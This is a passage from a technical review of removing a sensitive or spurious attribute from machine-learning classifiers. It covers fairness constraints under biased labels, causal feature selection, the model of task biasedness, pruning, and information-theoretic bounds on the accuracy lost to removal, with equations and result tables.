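Jones and colleagues tested the result on five medical image datasets, which covered chest X-rays, skin photographs and images of the back of the eye. They paired these with sex, race, age or skin type, giving 11 combinations of dataset and attribute. To erase the attribute, they trained a second output to predict it and trained the network to make those predictions fail, which is known as an adversarial method. They trained 660 networks in all, some of them with a variant that erases S separately within each class.

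When training and test images came from the same unaltered data, erasure left accuracy about the same or lowered it, for both groups in all 11 pairs. It lowered accuracy most where the attribute was hard to detect in the images. Jones and colleagues suggest that the traces of such attributes are harder to separate from signs of disease. This pattern doesn't follow from the futility result alone, and some of the loss may be specific to adversarial training.

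They then altered half of one group's positive training cases in one of three ways, by blurring the images, dropping the cases or labelling them negative, and tested on unaltered images. Where the attribute was easy to read, erasure raised accuracy for the altered group when the images had been blurred, but gave little benefit when cases had been dropped or mislabelled. Where the attribute was hard to read, erasure substantially lowered accuracy for both groups in all three versions.

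Surprisingly, erasure didn't help with mislabelled cases, and the experiments don't establish why. If the two groups had equally many positive cases, three quarters of all positive cases would be labelled correctly, so a classifier that couldn't tell the groups apart should learn to call them positive. In the altered group alone, only half would be labelled correctly, which should put a classifier that could tell the groups apart at a disadvantage. Jones and colleagues also treat the original datasets as unbiased, which they admit is rarely true of real data. A shift that should favour erasure in theory is therefore weak evidence that a particular method will benefit from it.

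### When the labels or the sample are wrong

In the futility result, harm means lower accuracy on the test labels. If those labels are wrong in the same way as the training labels, a classifier can become less accurate on them while predicting the true labels more accurately.

Wick, Panda and Tristan (2019), in *Unlocking Fairness*, demonstrated this by simulation, since the true labels are usually unknown. They treated the COMPAS records of who reoffended within two years as the truth and generated biased labels from them. They also subsampled the test data so that the true rate of reoffending was the same in both groups. They measured fairness by demographic parity, which requires a classifier to give the same share of each group a positive prediction. Among classifiers trained on the biased labels, the fairer ones were less accurate when tested on biased labels, which is the familiar trade-off,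 but more accurate when tested on the true labels.

*Recovering from Biased Data* (Blum and Stangl, 2019) shows how such a gain can arise. If the best possible classifier would accept 900 applicants from a disadvantaged group and be right about two thirds of them, 600 are positive cases and 300 are negative. When only a third of the positives but all of the negatives reach the training data, it contains 200 positives and 300 negatives, so ordinary training favours rejecting all 900 applicants.

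A constraint called equal opportunity can prevent this. It requires the classifier to accept the same share of positive cases in each group. Rejecting everyone in the disadvantaged group would then mean rejecting everyone in the other group too, where the data are sound and the extra errors would be obvious. Blum and Stangl proved that, with enough data, training under this constraint recovers the best classifier if

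(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)β − η] > 0

Here r is the disadvantaged group's share of the population, η is the best classifier's error rate, and β is the share of the group's positive cases that appear in the data. If r is 1/4 and η and β are both 1/3, the left side is about 0.22, so the constraint works. A similar condition covers mislabelled positives. If r is at most 1/4 and η is below 1/3, the constraint works however many positives are missing or mislabelled, provided some remain.

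The choice of constraint matters. Suppose half of each group is truly positive, the best classifier makes no errors, and half of the disadvantaged group's positives are missing from the data. The best classifier would accept a third of that group's recorded members and half of the other group's, so enforcing demographic parity on these records would rule it out. Sharma and Deshpande (2023) later proved in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* that the conditions for equal opportunity are necessary as well as sufficient. They also extended the result to classifiers whose error rate varies from case to case, and to any data distribution if the best classifier is fair and robust.

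None of this requires removing S, since Blum and Stangl's classifier can use group membership and the two groups may need different rules. If one rule suits both, a developer can simply learn it from the group with sound data. The result therefore supports constraining the use of S, and only sometimes deleting it.

Unequal measurement can also create a trade-off between fairness and accuracy. Suppose test scores separate qualified from unqualified applicants by three standard deviations in one group but only two in another, because the test measures the second group less precisely. With equal numbers of qualified and unqualified applicants, the most accurate cut-offs give error rates of about 7% and 16%. To make qualified applicants equally likely to pass in both groups, at least one cut-off has to move, which lowers accuracy. *Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?* (Dutta,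 Wei and colleagues, 2019) traces the trade-off to this kind of difference in measurement. It proves that there are always ideal distributions on which the fair classifier is also the most accurate, though the real population may not follow one. A more practical result in the paper gives a condition under which collecting more features makes the less well measured group easier to classify, and so eases the trade-off.

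Evidence from real labels is scarce. *ABCFair* (2024) used a dataset on school performance that has both biased and unbiased labels. As classifiers trained on the biased labels became fairer, they lost accuracy on those labels and gained accuracy on the unbiased ones. The methods with the best trade-off on the biased labels did worse on the unbiased ones, so a developer who chose a method by its score on biased test labels would have chosen a worse one. This is only one dataset, but it supports the simulations with real labels, which is where they are weakest.

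The argument depends on the groups' true rates of positive cases. Blum and Stangl assume these rates are equal, and Wick and colleagues made them equal in most of their tests. When Wick and colleagues used COMPAS without equalising the groups, enforcing parity lowered accuracy on the true labels at first, and raised it only once they had made the labels biased enough. A developer who sees unequal rates therefore needs evidence that the records are wrong before expecting a fairness constraint to improve accuracy.

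Selection bias also needs a different correction from mislabelling. In *Unlocking Fairness* (2019), Wick and colleagues kept label bias at 20% and made positive cases from the protected group less likely to enter the training data. Fair classifiers that equalised rates within those data overcorrected and became unfair to the other group. A method that equalised average predictions over a large unlabelled sample stayed close to parity, because the selection had not affected that sample. One of the paper's NeurIPS reviewers called the assumption that the unlabelled data are fair a critical limitation, and asked how anyone would gather such data.

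Another option is to reweight the training cases. *How to be fair?* (2024), which re-examined these experiments, found that a standard reweighting method corrected selection bias but not label bias. Blum and Stangl's own reweighting scheme can correct either bias alone but can fail when both occur. If a lender knows how likely it was to include each case, it can weight each one by the inverse of that probability. *Don't Throw it Away!* warns that this makes training unstable when the probability is small, since an applicant with a 1% chance of approval would count as 100 people.

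### Whether causal features generalise better

Many researchers expect the causes of a label to predict it more reliably in new settings than features that are merely correlated with it. If the mechanism by which the causes produce the label stays the same, a classifier that relies on it should keep working when everything else changes. Developers could then simply keep the causes and remove the other features.

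Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, tested that rule on 16 tasks with tabular data on health, work, education, benefits and politics. Each task had a natural shift, such as to a different group of people. They sorted the features into a strict set of clear causes and a wider set of arguable causes, then compared classifiers trained on each set with classifiers trained on all the features. For diabetes, the strict set held 4 of 25 features: sex, education, marital status and former smoking.

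Using all the features gave the best accuracy in both the original and the new domain in all 16 tasks, within statistical error. In seven tasks, accuracy also dropped significantly less between domains with all features than with the strict set. Even adding effects of the label, such as high blood pressure in the diabetes task, improved the causal classifiers' accuracy in the new domain in all five tasks that had such features. Methods designed to find stable relationships, including invariant risk minimisation, did no better than ordinary training on the arguable causes.

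The comparison put the strict sets at a disadvantage because they were often tiny. In two hospital tasks they had 5 features out of 7,491, and in seven tasks the classifiers that used them mostly predicted the more common label. This shows that keeping only a few well-established causes is a bad policy, but not that removing one suspect feature is also bad. A test closer to that question compared 500 random subsets of features with the full set for each task. No subset did significantly better, except for a few in a task about predicting whether students answer questions correctly. Those subsets all left out the skill being tested, which is almost certainly a cause of whether a student answers correctly.

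Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, looked at the three tasks with the largest gaps and replied that many of the features classed as causal were unstable. Place of birth and race, for example, were classed as causes of income, but their relationship to income changed considerably between domains. Many non-causal features barely changed, so including them helped. Machlanski and colleagues infer that the features had been misclassified or that unmeasured factors were interfering. The second explanation is plausible, but the first risks circularity, because if instability proves that a feature isn't a true cause, no data could show that true causes are unstable.

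They also simulated a case that favours the causal predictor. The outcome was

y = ax + s(b·r) + noise

with x as the causal feature, r as a set of other features, and s as the strength of their link to the outcome. Training used s = 1. The predictor with all features won when s stayed at 1, and the causal one won when s became −1. Since the equation computes y from r as well as x, calling only x causal is just a label, and what the simulation really varies is stability.

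The equation also shows how large a shift must be before removing r reduces error. If the features are independent and have unit variance, the predictor with all features has an extra squared error of (1 − s)²|b|², and the one without r has s²|b|². These are equal at s = ½, so using r helps until its link with the label has lost half its strength.

*When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) gives unmeasured factors as the main explanation. Suppose a hidden factor affects both the inputs and the outcome, and its average differs from place to place. The outcome may then rise with an input within every place but fall with it in the pooled data, a reversal known as Simpson's paradox. In a simulation of this, ordinary regression learned the wrong direction, as did methods that look for a single relationship that holds everywhere. Adding a feature that carries information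 about the hidden factor reduced the error, even though the feature did not cause the outcome.

The table gives accuracy in new domains from Reddy and colleagues' conference slides, *When Shifts Happen*.

| Training method | Causal features | Arguably causal | All features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted decision trees | 69.9% | 76.7% | 77.0% |
| Ordinary neural network | 69.7% | 73.8% | 73.3% |
| Group DRO | 69.6% | 73.5% | 72.3% |
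| Invariant risk minimisation | 61.2% | 63.0% | 64.9% |
| VREX, which penalises unequal losses across domains | 56.6% | 63.5% | 63.1% |

The strict set did worst with every method. Dropping only the features that were not even arguably causal raised accuracy by 0.5 to 1.2 points for three of the five methods, but the best result overall came from using all the features.

Causal predictors do predict better when something completely breaks the non-causal links. In a case study on lung cancer, *Can predictive models be used for causal inference?* (2023) compared a model that used all features with one limited by causal knowledge. The full model predicted slightly better in a second observational study, but the causal model predicted better in a randomised trial. Randomisation removes the links between a treatment and everything that normally goes with it, which is a bigger change than moving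 to another state or year.

Causal knowledge can also guide how new features are built without forbidding any. *CAFE* (2026) describes a system that does this with an approximate causal graph. Under artificial shifts that left the underlying mechanisms intact, its performance fell about a quarter to a third as much as the performance of the strongest correlation-guided systems. On US census data, it kept 91.4% to 95.2% of its performance when the test data came from Texas or Ohio instead of California, or from 2018 instead of 2014. In two of those three shifts, one of the correlation-guided systems did worse than using the raw features. Building new features from correlations can therefore hurt performance in a new domain, even where keeping the original features is safe.

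A developer with data from several hospitals or years can check whether S keeps the same relationship to the label across them, given the other features. This is more useful than checking whether S causes the label, since some causes turned out to have unstable relationships to the label, while many features that weren't causes had stable ones. Still, a link that has held in ten hospitals may fail in an eleventh, especially if that hospital selects or labels its patients differently.

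## Task biasedness: how far the label itself depends on the feature

A stable link makes it safe to use S, but the classifier might do just as well without it. In other tasks S is hard to replace, as with the identity terms in some of the comments Khani and Liang studied. Nahon and colleagues named this dependence task biasedness, and built a small model of how it affects the accuracy lost when S is removed.

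### The model

The model has N equally common classes, each with its own value of S, and three parameters. The agreement rate, ρ, describes the data. Model biasedness, φ, describes a trained classifier, and runs from 0 if it ignores S to 1 if it always follows S. Task biasedness, K, describes the task, and enters the model through one equation:

error from lacking S = K(1 − φ)

A classifier that fully follows S makes no errors of this kind, and one that ignores S makes them at rate K. The model assumes there are no errors unrelated to S.

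Nahon and colleagues measure performance as the mutual information between true and predicted labels, and plot it for ten classes at ρ = 0.9. They conclude that removing S improves performance when K is low and harms it when K is high. They therefore argue that debiasing should mean finding the right balance between features, which need not involve removing any. They call this fair use, but it lacks the guarantees for each group that formal definitions of fair use provide.

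Barbano, Tartaglione and Grangetto (2022) introduced and estimated the parameter φ in *Unsupervised Learning of Unbiased Visual Representations*. In their model, if a classifier's predictions agree with S in a share m of cases and it makes no unrelated errors, then φ = (m − ρ)/(1 − ρ). For the running example on balanced data, φ is 1 for S alone, 0.2 for the fallback policy and 0 once S is removed. These values equal the shares of predictions that change when S flips. On digits with coloured backgrounds, Barbano and colleagues found that φ increased with ρ and was highest early in training. Nobody has published a comparable estimate of K for any task discussed here.

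### When removal beats reliance

Accuracy follows from the model's two terms for correct predictions. The share of cases that match and that the classifier gets right is ρ[1 − K(1 − φ)]. The share that conflict and that it gets right is (1 − ρ)(1 − φ)(1 − K). They add up to

accuracy = (1 − K) + φ(K + ρ − 1)

Complete removal (φ = 0) gives 1 − K, and complete reliance (φ = 1) gives ρ. Removal is therefore better only if K is below 1 − ρ. This rule follows from Nahon and colleagues' terms, though they do not state it.

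| Data | K | S removed | Complete reliance on S |
|---|---|---|---|
| ρ = 0.9 | 0.05 | 95% | 90% |
| ρ = 0.9 | 0.3 | 70% | 90% |
| Ten classes, balanced (ρ = 0.1) | 0.05 | 95% | 10% |
| Ten classes, balanced (ρ = 0.1) | 0.3 | 70% | 10% |

When K is 0.3, removing the feature lowers accuracy by 20 points on data like the training set and raises it by 60 points on a balanced test set. Removal leaves accuracy unchanged when K is 0.1 on data like the training set and when K is 0.9 on the balanced set.

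A classifier without S can get 1/N of cases right by guessing, so K cannot exceed 1 − 1/N, which is the break-even value on balanced data (ρ = 1/N). On a balanced test set, removing S therefore cannot give lower accuracy than relying on it completely, however much the task needs S.

The coloured digits from *Invariant Risk Minimization* provide a rough check of the rule. The greyscale network's accuracy of about 73% would make K about 0.27. Colour agreed with the label in about 85% of training cases and 10% of test cases, so removing it should lower training accuracy and raise test accuracy, as it did. But telling low digits from high ones doesn't require colour, and nearly all of the 0.27 comes from the quarter of labels that the experimenters flipped at random. K includes this label noise because it is the model's only source of error.

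### Three problems with the model

The first is an arithmetical slip. The model's probabilities for the combinations of label, S and prediction should sum to 1, but when ρ is below 1, they do so only if φ and K are both 0 or both 1. Among conflicting cases, the published share of correct predictions is (1 − φ)(1 − K), and the share of predictions that follow S is φK. If φ and K are both 0.5, each share is a quarter, which leaves half of the conflicting cases with no outcome.

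Barbano and colleagues' earlier model had 1 − φ and φ in these places, which sum to 1, so adding K created the gap. The natural fix is to count the missing cases as errors. The break-even rule still holds, because a classifier that always follows S is wrong on every conflicting case, and one that doesn't use S is wrong at rate K.

A more serious problem is that the model does not support the advice to find a balance. Accuracy is linear in φ, so the best value of φ is always 0 or 1, except when K = 1 − ρ and φ makes no difference. Nahon and colleagues' measure of performance is convex in φ, so it also peaks at 0 or 1.

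Rearranging the formula as φρ + (1 − φ)(1 − K) shows why. This is the accuracy of a classifier that decides at random, case by case, whether to follow S or ignore it. A good classifier would instead fall back on S where C gives no answer. In the running example, K is 0.1 and ρ is 0.9, so the model predicts 90% accuracy for every value of φ, but the fallback policy scores 98%. So balancing the features can be good advice, but for a reason the model leaves out.

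The third problem is that Nahon and colleagues never estimate K, which they call an implicit property of the task, so a developer cannot look up its value for a new task and apply the rule.

### Pruning a trained network

The same paper introduces a method for removing S from a trained network by pruning, which deletes some weights and leaves the rest unchanged. Nahon and colleagues attach an extra output to R and train it to predict S, then give every weight a gate that can keep or delete it. They train the gates to keep the error on the label low while reducing the mutual information between S and the extra output's predictions. Each gate gradually becomes fully open or fully closed. A variant deletes whole neurons.

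| Task | Suspect feature | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (Biased-MNIST, ρ = 0.99) | Background colour | 88.5% | 97.8% |
| Objects (Corrupted CIFAR-10, ρ = 0.995) | Image distortion | 20.5% | 51.6% |
| Blond hair (CelebA) | Gender | 80.4% | 87.1% |
| Glasses (CelebA) | Gender | 98.4% | 98.6% |
| Digits (Multi-Color MNIST), average over groups | Two background colours | 58.9% | 36.4% |
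| The same digits, where both colours conflict | Two background colours | 7.7% | 35.9% |

These results show that an ordinary network can contain a smaller one that relies much less on S. On Biased-MNIST, the extra output's accuracy at predicting the colour fell from 98.5% to 15.7%, where guessing would give 10%. But the method can only uncover what the network has learned. At ρ = 0.999, the original network scored 10%, no better than guessing, and pruning raised this only to 22.3%.

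None of the tasks has a high K. A digit's shape determines its class whatever the background, and hair colour and glasses can be identified without knowing the person's gender. The glasses classifier barely encoded gender even before pruning, since the extra output predicted it no better than chance, so there was almost nothing to remove.

Average accuracy fell only on Multi-Color MNIST. The model predicts such a fall when K is high, but this one reflects the pruning method and this particular network, since the digit labels depend on the background no more than the labels in the other datasets do. After pruning, accuracy was between 34.6% and 39.9% in all four groups, so the network had largely stopped using the colours but had also lost much of its ability to recognise digits. Estimating K from the pruned network's accuracy would give 0.64 for a task where it should be close to zero.

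Giving removal too much weight does similar damage. When Nahon and colleagues weighted the removal of colour information 20 times as heavily as in their main experiments, accuracy on Biased-MNIST fell to 23.3%. The gates were trained on balanced data, where colour is unrelated to the digit, so an ideal method could have removed colour without reducing accuracy.

The need for balanced data is a limitation, because a developer who had enough of it could simply train on it. De Moura Matos, Sad Saoud and colleagues (2026) tried learning the gates from biased data instead in *Bias In, Bias Out?*, a follow-up that shares two authors with the original paper. With biased data, the 2024 method lowered accuracy on Biased-MNIST from 88.9% to 80.6%, while their new method, which gives more weight to the rare conflicting cases, raised it to 96.1%.

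More than half of that gain came from the weighting, which gave the gates a better balance of cases. With neither the weighting nor the term that penalises information about S, the pruned network scored 91.9%. The weighting alone raised this to 96.0%, and adding the penalty raised it to 96.1%, so on these digits the weighting improved accuracy far more than explicitly removing information did.

De Moura Matos and colleagues define bias without using K. They call a network biased if its predictions on balanced test data share more information with S than the labels do. This definition lets predictions depend on S as much as the labels do, but labels in a balanced test set share no information with S, so any dependence counts as bias, even if the label depends on S in the original task.

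Their one text task, detecting toxic comments, is the most likely to have a K above zero, given what Khani and Liang found about identity terms. Pruning raised worst-group accuracy on it from 59.6% to 80.4%. They do not report average accuracy for this task, where any loss from removing the feature would appear.

### A task that needs the feature

*Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) provides the closest thing to a test of high K, though it predates the term by two years. It distinguishes features by how changing them would affect the label. The probability of necessity is the chance that the label would change if S took another value and the rest of the text stayed the same. It is low for a director's name in a film review and high for the word "not". The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding S to a text would produce the label,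 and it is low for both. A classifier can therefore ignore the director's name, but it needs to use "not" together with the rest of the text.

They compared the two kinds of feature on the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. For the dispensable feature, they added two exclamation marks to a quarter of the examples, chosen so that 90% of those were labeled "neutral". The needed feature was the number of words the two sentences share. They trained RoBERTa on data in which S was independent of the label, then used a linear method to erase S from R step by step.

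Accuracy fell sharply once the word overlap became hard to recover from R, but erasing the exclamation marks hardly affected it. Task biasedness predicts this pattern, but the drop in accuracy does not measure K, for two reasons. Joshi and colleagues report accuracy for the group that erasure affected most, so the average loss was probably smaller. Erasing the overlap may also have destroyed information about which words the sentences share and how they fit together, which the task also needs.

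They also built an artificial task in which S is essential even when it is unrelated to the label by itself. Each input is a sequence of ten symbols. The label is 1 if either the first two symbols are identical or the symbol 2 appears somewhere, but not both. If each condition holds half the time, independently of the other, then the label can be predicted no better than chance from one condition alone, even though the two together determine it.

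The model of Nahon and colleagues cannot represent this task. With two classes and ρ = 0.5, it gives 50% accuracy at every level of reliance on the feature, from complete removal to complete reliance. No value of φ represents using both features together.

In networks trained on this task, S stayed easy to recover from R no matter how weakly S correlated with the label. In a second task, where the label depended only on the first two symbols, S became harder to recover as the correlation weakened. If S remains prominent in R after a developer balances the data, this may be because the label depends on S.

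Estimating necessity takes a lot of work, because someone has to alter examples and check what the right label would be. Necessity can also differ from K. For example, changing "not" might reverse a label, but if the surrounding grammar shows that a "not" was deleted, a classifier could still predict the label without seeing the word.

### Conditional dependence as a substitute for K

The nearest quantity a developer can measure is the conditional dependence, I(Y;S|C). One way to measure it is to train one classifier on C and another on both C and S, then compare their cross-entropy, the usual loss for predicted probabilities. *Estimating Conditional Mutual Information for Dynamic Feature Selection* (2023) proves that, for the best possible classifiers, the expected reduction in cross-entropy from adding a feature equals that feature's conditional dependence.

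Real classifiers are not optimal, so finding no improvement is weak evidence that S adds nothing. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (2024) describes the same asymmetry for conditional feature importance, a related measure of how much a model depends on a feature given the others. A nonzero value implies that the feature adds information about the label, but a value of zero rules this out only if the model is optimal.

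Conditional dependence also differs from the accuracy lost by removing a feature. *MinShap* (2026) proves that dropping a feature leaves the best achievable score unchanged exactly when its conditional dependence is zero, but this result is for scores that reward accurate probabilities. Accuracy depends only on which class is guessed. Suppose class 1 is always 90% likely given C, and learning S changes this to 80% in half of cases and 100% in the rest. S adds about 0.11 bits of information about the label, but the best guess is always class 1, so removing S doesn't reduce accuracy. In the running example, S also adds about 0.11 bits, but removing it lowers accuracy by 8 points.

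Unlike K, the conditional dependence changes with the data. In the running example it falls to zero at ρ = 0.5, while K stays at 0.1. This makes it more useful than K for deciding whether to remove the feature, provided the developer measures it on data that resemble the deployment distribution.

Task biasedness is difficult to measure in images. *Quantifying Spuriousness of Biased Datasets Using Partial Information Decomposition* (Halder, Hamman and colleagues, 2024) splits the information about the label into parts. Two of these add up to I(Y;S|C). They are unique information, which is in S but not in C, and synergistic information, which is available only from S and C together. The artificial task with the symbol 2 is purely synergistic. For the background in Waterbirds, the paper estimates the sum of the two parts at about 0.19 bits before balancing the groups and about 0.02 bits after.

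Their other figures cast doubt on these estimates. For the balanced images, they estimate that bird and background together carry 0.035 bits of information about the label. Yet a network trained on those images was at least 86.6% accurate in every group, which would require about 0.43 bits. Their method compresses each image into a few clusters, which seems to have removed most of the information about the bird. That loss would make C look less informative than it is, so S would seem to add more than it does.

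The problem is even clearer in a second dataset, which joins pictures of cars and trucks to handwritten digits, with the digit as S. In the balanced version, the digit gives no information about the vehicle, so its unique information should be zero, but the estimate was 0.25 bits. Halder and colleagues acknowledge that small changes in a dataset can greatly change the results, and that someone has to separate S from C first.

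Some newer tools measure only the marginal dependence, I(Y;S). *BiasEdit* (2026) selects the attribute that shares the most information with a class and edits it out of images, and *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (2025) uses the same quantity to score how useful an attribute would be as a shortcut. This can help find candidates for S, but a high score doesn't show whether the label itself depends on the feature or merely tends to occur with it. In the task with the symbol 2, the score would be zero even though the classifier needs the feature.

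## Estimating the cost of removal from the dataset

A developer cannot look up a task's biasedness, but can count how often each label occurs with each value of S. Before training a network, the developer can use these counts to calculate upper limits on accuracy for some kinds of removal. The limits apply to erasure and any other method that makes predictions independent of S, but not to deletion.

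### The base-rate bound

A group's base rate is the share of its members whose label is positive. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved that for any classifier whose predictions are independent of S, however it was trained, the error rates in two groups add up to at least the difference between the groups' base rates.

The proof is short. Independence means that the classifier labels the same share of each group positive. Call that share q, and the groups' base rates p₁ and p₂. Each mistake changes the number of positives by only one, so the classifier must be wrong about at least |p₁ − q| of the first group and |p₂ − q| of the second. The distance from p₁ to p₂ can't exceed the distance from p₁ to q plus the distance from q to p₂, so

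error₁ + error₂ ≥ |p₁ − q| + |q − p₂| ≥ |p₁ − p₂|

At least one group must therefore have an error rate of half the difference or more.

*Information-Theoretic Bounds on The Removal of Attribute-Specific Bias From Neural Networks* (Li, Khayatkhoei and colleagues, 2023) gives counts for CelebA, a collection of about 200,000 celebrity photographs. About 2% of the men and 24% of the women have blond hair, so if predictions of blond hair are independent of sex, the error rates for men and women must add up to at least 0.22. The minimum is higher for heavy makeup, about 0.66, because the base rates are 0.28% for men and 66% for women.

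The sum counts both groups equally. To get a minimum for the overall error rate, a developer can multiply the difference in base rates by the smaller group's share of the data. Men make up 42% of CelebA, so the minimum is about 9% for blond hair and 27% for heavy makeup. A classifier could reach this minimum only by classifying every woman correctly and wrongly labelling enough men as positive to match the women's rate. A classifier that answered "no" for everyone would have error rates of 15% for blond hair and 39% for heavy makeup.

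In the running example, 90% of cases with one value of S belong to class 1, as do 10% of cases with the other value. The difference is 0.8 and the groups are equally large, so predictions independent of S must be wrong at least 40% of the time. Deleting S gave an error rate of only 10% because C still predicts S, so the predictions can depend on S through C.

Partial independence relaxes the bound. If the shares of positive predictions in the two groups differ by g, then

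error₁ + error₂ ≥ |p₁ − p₂| − g

Zhao and Gordon tested this on Adult, a set of US census records from 1994 in which 31.0% of the men and 11.3% of the women earned at least $50,000 a year. They trained a network to predict income while making sex hard to recover from R, and varied the weight given to hiding sex. The last column follows from the formula.

| Weight on hiding sex | Overall error | Sum of the two error rates | Difference in positive predictions | Minimum sum |
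|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.7% | 0.275 | 0.189 | 0.008 |
| 1 | 16.2% | 0.286 | 0.113 | 0.084 |
| 5 | 16.6% | 0.295 | 0.032 | 0.165 |
| 50 | 20.1% | 0.360 | 0.028 | 0.169 |

The results are consistent with the bound, but the bound would not have predicted them well. The ordinary network's error rates already added up to more than 0.197, the difference in base rates, so the bound could not show whether hiding sex would increase the error. Most of the increase came from raising the weight from 5 to 50, which added 3.5 points to the overall error but barely reduced the difference in positive predictions.

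To estimate how much removing the feature would increase error, a developer can take an ordinary classifier's scores and set a separate cut-off for each group so that the same share of each passes. If the scores are accurate probabilities based on all the inputs, no classifier that passes equal shares can make fewer errors on those inputs. The extra errors are then the smallest increase that removing the feature could cause.

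The bound also depends on the data used to evaluate the classifier. Suppose a classifier recognises blond hair perfectly. On a test set where half the men and half the women are blond, its predictions are independent of sex. On the original photographs, the same classifier labels 24% of women and 2% of men as blond, so its predictions depend on sex. The relevant base rates are therefore those of the deployment distribution.

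### The information bound

Li and colleagues proved a related bound that works for any number of labels and groups, and for partial erasure:

I(R;Y) ≤ I(R;S) + H(Y|S)

R carries at least as much information about Y and S together as about Y alone, so I(R;Y) ≤ I(R;Y,S). The right-hand side equals I(R;S) + I(R;Y|S), the information R carries about S plus what R adds about the label Y once S is known. The second term cannot exceed H(Y|S), the uncertainty about Y that remains once S is known, so I(R;Y) ≤ I(R;S) + H(Y|S).

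After full erasure, I(R;S) is zero, so R carries at most H(Y|S) of information about the label Y. If the input determines the label, R could have carried all of H(Y) before erasure. The loss of label information is then at least H(Y) − H(Y|S), which is the marginal dependence I(Y;S).

The marginal dependence poorly predicts how much performance drops after deletion, but it gives a lower bound on the drop after erasure if the input determines the label.

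The table applies both bounds to CelebA. Information is in nats, the natural-logarithm unit that Li and colleagues use. One nat is about 1.44 bits.

| | Blond hair | Heavy makeup |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate, men | 2% | 0.28% |
| Base rate, women | 24% | 66% |
| Minimum sum of error rates | 0.22 | 0.66 |
| Minimum overall error | 9% | 27% |
| Uncertainty about the label, H(Y) | 0.42 | 0.67 |
| Minimum loss of information, I(Y;S) | 0.06 | 0.29 |
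| Loss as a share of H(Y) | 14% | 43% |

The minimum loss from erasing sex, as a share of the information about the label, is therefore about three times as large for makeup as for blond hair. This loss comes from the correlation between sex and the label in the photographs. For makeup, it would disappear in a collection where men and women wore makeup equally often. Neither figure measures task biasedness. K should be close to zero for both labels, because someone can see whether a person is wearing makeup or has blond hair without knowing the person's sex.

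### When S almost determines the label

Li and colleagues then tested how well removal methods work as the correlation becomes extreme. They began with handwritten digits in which each digit had its own colour, with some random variation. The smaller the variance, the more accurately colour predicted the digit. Earlier papers had tested variances from 0.02 to 0.05, where removal methods clearly helped. Li and colleagues extended the range down to zero, trained each network 15 times, and tested on digits with random colours.

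Every method had a breaking point, a variance below which it did no better than an ordinary network. The breaking points were 0.002 for CSAD, 0.007 for BackMI, 0.009 for LNL and 0.012 for EnD. LNL and EnD had performed similarly in the usual range, so results on moderately biased data did not show which would work better under strong bias.

The same decline appeared on CelebA, with blond hair as the label, and on Adult, with income as the label. Sex was the suspect feature in both. The most extreme version left out every conflicting case, so in CelebA all the women were blond and none of the men were. The table compares an ordinary network with six removal methods, including one by Nam and colleagues that trains a second network on the first one's failures.

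| Test data | Ordinary network | Six removal methods |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA, balanced | 66.1% | 63.2% to 66.8% |
| CelebA, conflicting cases only | 33.9% | 29.1% to 33.9% |
| Adult, balanced | 50.6% | 50.1% to 50.8% |
| Adult, conflicting cases only | 1.2% | 0.4% to 1.4% |

No method beat the ordinary network by a meaningful margin. On Adult, all the networks had in effect learned to predict sex. On CelebA, they had also learned something about hair, since otherwise they would have got nearly all the conflicting cases wrong. The methods also removed little of the information about sex, at most 3.5% in CelebA and no measurable amount in Adult by Li and colleagues' estimates.

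As Li and colleagues put conflicting cases back, the methods began to remove information about sex only after passing their breaking points. The researchers suggest that the training objectives gave more weight to predicting the label than to removing S, so the methods favored prediction when the two aims clashed.

### An information limit or too few conflicting cases

Li and colleagues use their bound to explain these failures, but the bound applies to data in which S and the label are correlated. They measured accuracy on balanced data, where S is independent of the label and the bound allows a perfect score.

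If every woman in the training data is blond and no man is, a network that recognises blond hair perfectly also encodes sex perfectly on that data, even if it uses only hair. An objective that penalises information about sex will therefore penalise this network, although it has learned the right solution. Training on this data cannot remove all information about sex and still produce a network that recognises blond hair perfectly, and the resulting damage can carry over to balanced data.

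A shortage of conflicting cases is a different obstacle. When there are none, "blond hair means yes" and "female means yes" fit the training data equally well. The data doesn't show which rule the developer wanted, so methods that don't try to erase a feature have the same problem. A few conflicting cases make the two rules distinguishable, but they may be too few for a network to learn from.

The experiments can't separate these explanations. In CelebA, Li and colleagues kept the 89,754 matching photographs fixed and varied the number of conflicting ones, up to about 73,000 in the original data. Each addition raised H(Y|S) and gave the networks more conflicting cases to learn from. A cleaner test would enlarge the whole dataset while keeping the proportions fixed. The information limit depends only on proportions, so it wouldn't change, and any improvement would have to come from the larger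 number of conflicting cases.

Some evidence favours the shortage explanation. On coloured digits, De Moura Matos and colleagues gained far less from penalising information about S than from giving conflicting cases more weight. Li and colleagues' warning about small datasets also fits this explanation better, since their bound has no term for dataset size.

The remedies differ too. A developer with too few conflicting cases can collect more of them or give them more weight. If erasure conflicts with the task on the deployment distribution itself, more data with the same proportions won't help, and the developer has to accept partial removal or a higher error rate.

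### Whether dataset statistics predict the outcome

Both bounds give the minimum loss of accuracy under ideal conditions. The evidence is mixed on whether a developer can use such statistics to predict what an actual method will do.

In *Fair Attribute Classification through Latent Space De-biasing*, Ramaswamy, Kim and Russakovsky (2020) distinguished labels that depend on S from labels that only correlate with it. They inspected 26 CelebA attributes and judged six to be gender-dependent because annotators seemed to apply different standards to men and women. For instance, men labelled "young" looked much older than women with the same label. They judged 14 others, such as glasses and smiling, to be gender-independent, and found the remaining six too inconsistently labelled to classify.

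To weaken the correlation with gender, they used an image generator to make pairs of faces with the same attribute but opposite gender, and added 160,000 of these pairs to the training data. They measured accuracy by average precision, which summarises how well a classifier ranks positive images above negative ones. They measured fairness partly by the difference between men and women in the false negative rate, which is the share of positive images the classifier misses.

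Average precision fell by 0.8 points for the gender-dependent attributes and 0.9 for the gender-independent ones. The gender-dependent attributes should have lost more if the label's dependence on gender determined the loss. The difference in false negative rates narrowed by 2.3 points for the first set and 2.8 for the second, a gap well within the margins of error. This comparison is only a weak test of task biasedness, because adding balanced images does not erase gender.

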